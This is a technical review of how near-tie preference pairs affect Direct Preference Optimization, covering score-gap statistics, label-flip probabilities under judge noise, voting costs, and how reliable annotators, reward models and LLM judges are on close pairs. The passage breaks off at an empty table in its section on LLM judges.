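# Near-Tie Preference Pairs in Direct Preference Optimization: Label Noise, Gradient Noise and Filtering by Score Gap

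## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and three kinds of small margin

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score, to people's choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss.

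In many of these comparisons, the two answers are about equally good, so the choice of which one to label "better" is nearly arbitrary. Anyone who builds a preference dataset has to decide what to do with these near-ties.

### How a preference dataset comes about

To build preference pairs, developers usually sample several responses to a prompt, from one or more models, and have a person, a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade) score each one. They then pick two of the responses and label the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The difference between the two scores is the score gap, which the dataset may record but DPO does not use.

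*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset used in many DPO experiments, is an example of these steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall rating.

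That produces four scored responses per prompt, but a preference pair needs only two. Argilla, which publishes preference datasets, averaged each response's four ratings; according to the notes in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, its earlier versions then picked one rejected response at random. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a similar rule for its UltraFeedback subsets, pairing the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. The selection rule can change the score gap considerably. If the four responses score 8.5, 8, 6 and 3, pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 5.5, while picking the rejected response at random gives a gap of 0.5 one time in three, with the same preference label in both cases.

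Some current pipelines are stricter. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that scores helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and kept the pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

DPO needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and it normally uses the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

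$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 0.5 gives about 0.62, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the model doesn't allow for ties, so one response always wins.

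Rafailov and colleagues get from here to a loss in a few steps. They begin with the goal of the older procedure: maximize the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that solves this problem, $\pi^*$, has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

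$Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded labels yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

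Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO. So $h(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more probable a response is under the model in training than under the reference model. The implicit margin is $m = \beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))$, and each pair contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss.

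The scores only determine which response becomes $y_w$; they do not appear in this formula. At the first training step the model equals its reference, so a pair with a score gap of 8 and a pair with a gap of 0.5 both have an implicit margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, describe the same fact in terms of the loss's target, which is a preference probability of 1 for every pair. A model can reach that target only with an infinite reward difference. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list among DPO's key limitations that it ignores how distinguishable two responses are.

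The derivation does not require the score gap if the labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model. If a hundred raters compared a close pair, perhaps 55 would pick one response and 45 the other. Training on all hundred labels would pull the implicit margin toward the correct value, $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. But a preference dataset normally holds one label per pair. When the higher of two fixed scores decides that label, a gap of 0.5 produces the same winner every time, and the training data omits the 45 dissenting votes.

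### Small gap, small implicit margin, similar text

Papers on this subject use the terms "small-margin", "hard", "ambiguous" and "similar" for pairs, but these terms do not always refer to the same property. Below, an invented pair illustrates each meaning.

One kind of small margin is a small gap between the scores of the two responses. For example, a prompt asks for a name for a café run by two retired sailors. A judge scores the chosen response, "The Second Anchor", 7.5 and the rejected one, "Dry Dock", 7. The two names share no words, but another judge could easily reverse their ranking. A pair is a near-tie if its score gap is small compared with the error in the scores.

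A pair can have a small *implicit margin* even when its score gap is large. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" scores 10 and "Sydney" scores 1. The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05. At the first step, the model in training assigns the same probabilities, so the implicit margin is zero, even though the model already strongly favors the right answer. The implicit margin measures change from the reference, so every pair starts at zero. If training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.02, the implicit margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is only about 0.1.

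Two responses can have *nearly identical text* but differ clearly in quality. Suppose a problem asks how many pens remain after a shop with 12 boxes of 15 pens gives away 8. One solution reads "12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 8 = 172." The other is the same except that its final answer is 162, which is wrong. An answer checker would score them 1 and 0, the widest gap its scale allows. The label on such a pair is not in doubt, but the pair can cause other problems in training, including likelihood displacement (a fall in the probability of the chosen response).

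The properties can coincide. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses fill a blank with the word "INFUSE" and differ only in using "into" or "to", and both scored 8.0. Across the dataset, they found that the rating gap rises with the gap assigned by a separate reward model but correlates negatively with the distance between the two responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their text). They call the negative correlation counter-intuitive and suspect the embedding model. Whatever its cause, it makes text similarity a poor proxy for a small score gap.

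Chen and colleagues used two definitions of a tie in one paper. For translation, the tied pair was the two outputs with the smallest difference in BLEURT, an automatic quality score. Their summarization data had no such scores, so they trained a DPO model on all of it and then treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data. Some of the pairs that this one model failed to separate may be close in quality, and others may simply be hard to learn.

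### Where near-ties come from and how common they are

One source of small margins is sampling. In the standard DPO pipeline, both responses come from the same model, so they tend to share strengths and faults. Drawing more samples helps only if the selection rule uses them to widen the gap. Chen and colleagues drew 32 translations of each sentence from one model and built two datasets of about 16,000 pairs, one using the pair with the widest gap for each sentence and the other using the pair with the narrowest. Cui and colleagues included responses from different models in UltraFeedback partly to avoid this similarity.

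Coarse scales are another source, since a whole-number scale either hides small differences in quality or turns them into a full point. A wider scale helps less than expected because LLM judges use few of its values. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five. Two or more responses tied for the top score in 60–66% of prompts on a 1–5 scale, 40–47% on the 0–100 scale and 28% in GPT-4's original scores. When responses tie at the top, the chosen response is a random pick among them, but the pair can still have a wide score gap if the rejected response comes from the bottom of the list.

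Judge scores also cluster closely, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports for the Tülu preference data, a public mixture of 273,000 pairs. On a 1–10 scale, chosen responses often scored above 8 and rejected ones only slightly lower.

Responses with tied scores can still differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as a judge on a 0–100 scale. The judge gave only about 20 distinct scores and tied 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among pairs with tied scores but a reference preference, the direct answers were right 78.5% of the time. Much of the tying therefore came from the number format. People declare ties less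 often than the judge's scores produced them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across model pairs, rising to 21.1% for closely matched ones.

The third source of small margins is the model's own improvement during training. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses, grades them, trains with DPO on its best against its worst, and repeats. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of this on Llama3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini as an external grader. The score gap between the two responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them grew more alike. This result comes from one model and from a baseline the paper set out to beat, but it is plausible that the gap narrows as the worst responses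 improve.

Pang and colleagues give the most direct figure for finished datasets. They state that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and in a 7,000-pair Argilla mixture have a score gap below 1.0, but their own counts for UltraFeedback do not quite match this.

| Gap below | Pairs, per Pang and colleagues | Share they give | Share of 61,000 | If scores move in half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
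| 0.5 | about 6,000 (7,387 elsewhere in the paper) | 10% | 10–12% | exact ties |
| 1 | 18,653 | 25% | 31% | gap of 0 or 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 50% | 50% | gap of 1.0 or less |

The figure of one half corresponds to the threshold of 1.5. The ratings in the paper's examples are all whole or half points, so a difference "below 1.5" is a difference of 1.0 or less, and the claim is probably right if "less than" is changed to "at most". The 25% figure looks like a mistake. On this reading, about three in ten UltraFeedback pairs differ by less than a point, and roughly one in nine is an exact tie, where the scores give no reason to label one response as chosen. The paper gives no such counts for Argilla. None of these shares measures near-ties in the strict sense, because that also requires knowing the size of the scores' error.

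### What "instability" can mean

Pang and colleagues write that close pairs can "destabilize training", a phrase that covers several symptoms. The mildest is a loss that falls slowly or fluctuates. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. On the closest pairs, the loss fell more slowly and the implicit margins stayed smaller. This is slow learning, which one would also expect from labels that carry little information.

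Instability can also mean that similar runs give very different results. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports 16 DPO configurations with different values of $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps. One improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks, while another lowered its banking score to 0.01. These runs show how sensitive DPO is to its settings. Testing whether near-ties cause such a spread would require repeating runs with the same settings and changing only the pairs.

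"Collapse" has two nearly opposite senses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of DPO without its per-example weight could make the language model degenerate. Wang and colleagues use "collapse" for training that stalls because the two responses become so alike that the gradient shrinks toward zero. A run that stalls this way would show a flat loss curve, which looks stable on a plot.

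## How noise in scores reverses the label on a close pair

A judge that grades the same response twice may give it 7 the first time and 7.5 the second. If two responses differ in quality by less than half a point, an error of that size can give the worse one the higher score, and it is then labeled "chosen". This happens more often when the quality gap is small relative to the error.

### From score error to a flipped label

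Suppose each response has a true quality $q$, and a judge's score $s$ equals that quality plus a random error $e$:

$$s_1 = q_1 + e_1, \qquad s_2 = q_2 + e_2, \qquad e_1, e_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, t^2)$$

The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. Let response 1 be the better one, with a true gap $D = q_1 - q_2 > 0$. The score gap is then $D + (e_1 - e_2)$. Variances of independent errors add, so $e_1 - e_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2 + t^2} = t\sqrt{2}$. The label flips when this difference falls below $-D$, which happens with probability

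$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-D}{t\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Take $t = 0.5$, a round number chosen for illustration. A true gap of 0.1 then gives a flipped label about 44% of the time, a gap of 0.5 gives 24%, a gap of 1 gives 8%, and a gap of 2 gives 0.2%.

The chance of a reversed label depends only on the ratio of $D$ to $t$. For a judge with twice the error, the 24% chance applies to a true gap of 1, so a gap threshold that suits one judge may not suit another.

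The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 for comparisons of stimuli such as weights and handwriting. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that it differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in the distribution of the errors. Normal errors give Thurstone's formula, while errors from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) give the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. The choice makes little difference for close pairs. With the same error variance as above, the sigmoid gives flip rates of 44%, 22%, 7% and 0.6%.

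Whether the two errors are independent matters more. If a judge is harsh on a whole topic, both scores drop together and the error cancels in the gap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the flip rate at $D = 0.5$ falls from 24% to 16%. A systematic bias can raise the flip rate. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response is longer, and the longer one is worse by half a point, the bias cancels the true gap and the label is wrong half the time. With a bonus of a full point, the label is wrong 76% of the time, whereas independent errors of equal size can never push the flip rate above one half.

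### Working back from the observed gap

Someone building a dataset sees the score gap and not the true one, so the useful question is how likely the label is to be wrong given the gap on record. That depends on how widely true gaps vary across the dataset. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, counting a gap as negative when the second response is better. By Bayes' rule, after an observed gap of $g$, the true gap has mean

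$$\frac{1}{1 + 2t^2}\,g = \tfrac{2}{3}\,g$$

and variance $2t^2/(1+2t^2) = 1/3$. The label is wrong if the true gap has the opposite sign, which has probability $\Phi(-1.155\,g)$.

| Gap | Label wrong if this is the true gap | Label wrong if this is the observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 28% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% |

The last column is higher because observed gaps tend to be larger than true ones. An observed gap of 1 could come from a true gap of 0.7 and an error of +0.3, or from a true gap of 1.3 and an error of −0.3. The two errors are equally likely, but small true gaps are more common than large ones, so the first case is more likely. On average, the true gap is two thirds of the observed one.

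Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses makes the score gap overstate the quality gap by more points, because noise tends to have raised the highest score and lowered the lowest. Under the same assumptions, the two responses picked from four differ by about 1.8 points in score and 1.2 in quality. With 32 responses, they differ by about 3.6 and 2.4.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in a related setting. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and the rewrite with the highest score on a small test set was selected from each batch of four. With 16 test items, the winner's true advantage over its batch was 1–51% of the measured one. The Bayes formula above, adapted to their setting, predicted this shrinkage fairly well, but it predicted too little shrinkage where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.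 The same could happen with preference data, because a few terrible responses would widen the overall spread of gaps and make the scores look more reliable than they are on ordinary pairs.

Statisticians know the problem from published research, where results large enough to be statistically significant get the attention. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the relative exaggeration of such results grows as a study's power (its chance of detecting the effect) falls. A score-gap threshold is a similar filter, and it exaggerates gaps most when the true gaps are small compared with the error in the scores.

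Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue that this bias can be useful. In their analysis, noise in the reward gap pulls the fitted reward parameters toward zero, as if the responses differed less than they do. Selecting pairs with large observed gaps also selects errors that favor the chosen response, which pushes the parameters back away from zero. They add that training then needs regularization or early stopping, since the parameters can otherwise grow without limit. They also found that pairs with the widest gaps under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score. One would expect this if part of each wide gap was the first model's error.

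### Wrong labels and pairs with no right label

So far we have assumed that one response is better and that a flipped label is a mistake. This is true of the earlier arithmetic problem, where an annotator who prefers the wrong answer, 162, has made an error that a more careful annotator would avoid. The two café names may instead be a case of indeterminacy. If people split evenly between "The Second Anchor" and "Dry Dock", neither label is right, and more careful annotation would not produce a right one.

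The Bradley-Terry formula can describe either disagreement among consistent raters or the errors of one careless judge. Sun and colleagues derive it from a population of raters who each have a fixed bias and always choose consistently, so the only randomness is in which rater the developer asks. On this reading, when raters split 55 to 45 on a close pair, nobody has made a mistake, and they would still disagree even if the developer knew both rewards exactly.

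Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, split the variation in human ratings into three parts: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to pick one option when several seem reasonable. These can produce the same vote count. Suppose 60% of raters choose response A over B. It could be that everyone prefers A but 40% misclicked, that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% find both equally good and choose at random. To identify the last case, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable.

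In training, a flipped label should be reversed, while a label on an evenly split pair should not push the model toward either response. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) build a loss on this distinction, treating each label as clean, flipped or tied. Their "tie" category also includes pairs on which the model in training does not yet have enough evidence to favor either response, and some of those may have a clear answer.

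### Noise that strikes every pair equally

Much of the research on noisy preferences makes the simpler assumption that every label has the same chance of being wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines both this kind of noise and a kind that depends on the reward gap. In its "ε-mislabeled" data, each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$. In its "ω-uncertain" data, the label favors the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*/\omega)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the true reward difference. A larger $\omega$ brings this probability closer to 1/2 for every pair, but close pairs always have the noisiest labels.

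Whether filtering by score gap can work depends largely on which of these assumptions is true. In the score-noise example above, about 20% of all labels are wrong. Pairs with an observed gap below 0.5 make up 32% of the data but contain 63% of the wrong labels. Dropping them cuts the error rate among the remaining pairs to 11%, although about six in ten of the discarded labels were correct. If the same 20% of wrong labels were spread evenly across all pairs, dropping close pairs would shrink the dataset and leave the error rate at 20%.

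The average flip rate may be enough for some questions. Im and Li prove that a model with enough data can still learn to rank pairs correctly under heavy noise. The number of pairs it needs grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 100 at 45%. They expect the result to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with the average in place of $\varepsilon$. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI's behavior, flipping up to half of the labels. Under both kinds of noise, accuracy fell sooner on the set whose positive and negative examples were closer together in the model's embeddings. This closeness does not measure the score gap.

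Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the uniform rate and model a label in two stages. First, a person forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, favoring the response listed as chosen with probability $p$. Then something external, such as distraction or tampering, flips the label with a probability $\varepsilon_x$ that depends on the pair. The chance of the recorded label is

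$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tilde{p} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon_x)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The second form shows that flips change $\tilde p$ less the closer a pair is to a tie, and not at all when $p = 0.5$. A flip rate of 10% lowers $\tilde p$ from 0.95 to 0.86 on a clear pair, but only from 0.55 to 0.54 on a close one. Labels alone cannot separate the two stages, because a pair with $p = 0.6$ and no flips gives the same distribution of labels as one with $p = 0.7$ and a flip rate of 25%.

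Xu and colleagues therefore estimate $\varepsilon_x$ from other features: the lengths of the two responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and the rewards implied by the model in training, including the size of the implicit margin. They do not use the external score gap. Their loss gives a pair no weight when $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$, which they interpret as an ambiguous preference. But in their equations, an ambiguous preference has $p = 0.5$. A value of $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ means that the second stage randomizes the label, however clear the original preference was.

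Xu and colleagues' experiments with added noise provide little evidence about near-ties, because the researchers first removed every UltraFeedback pair with a score gap of 0.5 or less to start from cleaner data. This left 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. The roughly 18,700 pairs removed match the 18,653 that Pang and colleagues counted below a gap of 1, which supports the earlier guess that these scores come in half-point steps. Xu and colleagues then flipped labels using a randomly generated rule based on features of the pair. When they trained Pythia-1B with ordinary DPO, its accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses fell from 68% with no added flips to 52% with 40% flipped. The flipped pairs were fairly clear ones, where the equation above predicts the most damage.

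Simulations can also combine several kinds of noise. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which compares short stretches of simulated behavior instead of text, draws each label from a sigmoid of the true gap and then flips it at a fixed rate. It labels nearly equal pairs 0.5 instead of choosing a winner.

### What it costs to settle a pair by voting

An obvious remedy for a noisy label is to ask again and take the majority. Suppose $n$ independent voters each pick the better response with probability $p$. The number of correct votes averages $np$, with standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, this average must lie about 1.645 standard deviations above $n/2$, which gives

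$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

When each vote on a close pair is right 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A clear pair, where each vote is right 90% of the time, needs only three votes, so the close pair takes about 90 times as many. With three votes on the clear pair, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the majority is right about 97% of the time.

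In the score-noise model with $t = 0.5$, a pair with a true gap of 0.5 takes nine votes to label reliably by majority, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 takes about 210. Averaging the scores takes fewer samples than counting votes, because a vote discards the size of the difference. At a gap of 0.1, about 135 independent scores for each response would be enough.

Even these figures assume that a better response exists. Showing that people are not evenly split takes more votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses a standard formula for comparing two models, $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$ with $\delta = p - \tfrac12$, for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level. Applied to one pair, the formula gives about 1,050 votes at $p = 0.55$. If people are evenly split, no number of votes will identify a winner, though a large enough sample will show that the split is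 close to even.

### Why repeated calls to one judge are not independent votes

Part of an LLM judge's error changes from call to call because the model samples its output at random. Averaging repeated calls on the same pair removes only this part. If the judge overrates confident wording, it will probably do so on every call, so a developer who called it 270 times would mostly measure the judge's biases.

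Suppose the error of 0.5 in each score combines a part that stays the same every time a response is scored, with standard deviation 0.4, and a part that changes with each scoring, with standard deviation 0.3 (the squares add up to 0.25). At a true gap of 0.5, scoring each response once flips the label 24% of the time. Averaging unlimited scorings lowers that rate only to 19%. At a true gap of 0.1, the rate falls from 44% to 43%.

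*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled each judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and estimated how strongly the judge's errors were correlated across calls. The correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges, where 1 would mean that every call is right or wrong together. Extra votes barely changed the verdicts of the smallest Qwen3 judge, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was right less than half the time, three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%.

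Using different judges helps more, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ rises toward a limit of $1/\bar\phi$. Nine models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had an average correlation of 0.39. They were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The same panel was worth 2.0 votes on a test of preference pairs.

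*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes overall and 3.4 on UltraFeedback. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. By this measure, both panels fall far short of the 270 independent votes that a 55% pair requires.

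## How reliable annotators, reward models and LLM judges are on close pairs

If scores contain random error, labels should become less reliable as the gap shrinks. Researchers have measured this for people, reward models and LLM judges. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so most of these studies count how often two fallible sources agree. If one source picks the better response with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

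$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs if their errors are independent, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 70%. Agreement can therefore be low even when one of the two raters is good. Shared errors raise agreement, so two raters who both favor long answers will agree often, whether or not they are right.

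### People

The simplest test of an annotator's reliability is to have them judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two chatbot answers to one of their own past queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the other 12 "slightly better" cases, they may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their preference. Because the sample is small, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The researchers still thought the slight preferences were too inconsistent to use, and built their reward model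 on 291 clear ones.

Different people also disagree more when the answers are close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set came entirely from Gemini-2.5-Flash. For a sample of 50 questions, one annotator compared each pair in one order and another compared it in the reverse order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The hard comparisons took 10.4 minutes on average, and the easy ones took 7.3.

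Annotators appear much more reliable in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia in which they mark each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) withheld one annotator's vote on a pair and checked it against the others, counting it only if the remaining annotators all favored the same response. The withheld vote agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their average preference strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

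The selection rule hides much of the disagreement. If two of three annotators favor one response, only the dissenter's vote counts, because withholding either of the other votes leaves two annotators who disagree. The published counts are consistent with 2,349 pairs on which all three annotators agreed and 118 pairs with one dissenter, so about 5% of the counted pairs had any dissent. This rate is so low that someone probably removed disputed judgments before the data was released.

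The public version of the older HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out pairs with high disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotations for the full set of 12,000 pairs and found that annotators favored opposite responses on 24% of them. On the 10,000 pairs of MultiPref, another human-labeled dataset, the figure was 39%. Both figures exclude pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, and so miss some of the closest pairs.

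In Chatbot Arena, people declare more ties between closely matched models, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin. But two evenly matched models can still give very different answers to one prompt. The paper's data on generated images are closer to comparisons of single pairs. Among 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two image models, each with at least ten decisive votes, 14.2% had a split no wider than 60 to 40. Votes were also often close on a site where voters could run the code that two models wrote, with 41% of model pairs in the same range.

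### Reward models

In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators had recorded how strongly they preferred each chosen response, and the weaker the preference, the less accurate the reward models were on held-out pairs.

| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
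|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

In the weakest category, every figure is within about five points of 50%. Errors in the labels may explain much of this. By the formula above, a reward model that is right 75% of the time would match labels that are right 60% of the time on only 55% of pairs. Weak preferences were also common. More than half of the safety pairs must have been in the two weaker categories, because otherwise the safety model's accuracy on all safety pairs would have been higher than 64.5%.

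Reward models can also help check human labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human-labeled data from Anthropic, shuffling the training order each time. For every pair, they averaged the ten score gaps, counting a gap as negative when a model scored the rejected response higher. They sorted a validation set by this average, divided it into groups of 500, and used GPT-4 to relabel the pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 95.6% of the group with the highest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the most negative average.

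In the most negative group, the ten models scored the rejected response clearly higher, so these pairs are not near-ties. GPT-4 agreed with the models on 83.6% of them, so most of the human labels there are probably reversed. About a quarter of pairs in the training data had a negative average gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. A filter based only on the absolute size of the gap would discard the arbitrary labels near zero but keep the probably reversed ones in the most negative group.

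Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The models trained on pairs with score gaps near zero were right about half the time on the validation set, so they learned almost nothing from those labels. Models trained on the pairs with the most negative gaps did worse than chance, and reversing the labels improved their accuracy.

The ten models' scores also varied more on some pairs than on others. The standard deviation across models was 0.22 on an ambiguous pair with an average gap of 0.003, and 0.99 on a pair with an average gap of 9.16. The simple noise model assumes the same amount of error in every score, so if errors are smaller on close pairs, it overstates how often their labels flip. But the ten models differed only in training order, so the variation between them doesn't reflect any mistakes they share.

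A reward model can also fail on similar responses when one is clearly better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, paired right and wrong answers from the same model to the same test question. Nine reward models picked the right answer in 56–69% of pairs on average. None exceeded 59% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Every pair had a correct label, so these errors came from the reward models.

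Reward models can clearly favor one response even when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested two strong reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, on MultiPref. The Skywork model gave its favored response an average win probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most annotators called the pair a tie.

The reward gap did not identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often one of these contested pairs had a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. The rate was 49% for one reward model and 40% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. Discarding pairs with a small reward gap would therefore leave most of the contested pairs in the training data.

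### LLM judges

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how a judge's reliability varies with score gap. AI agents rebuilt figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, while people compared two slides without knowing which system had made each one. Leaving out ties, Fan and colleagues counted how often the judge gave the higher score to the slide that a person preferred.

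| Judge's margin | Pairs (one run) | Agreement, one run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
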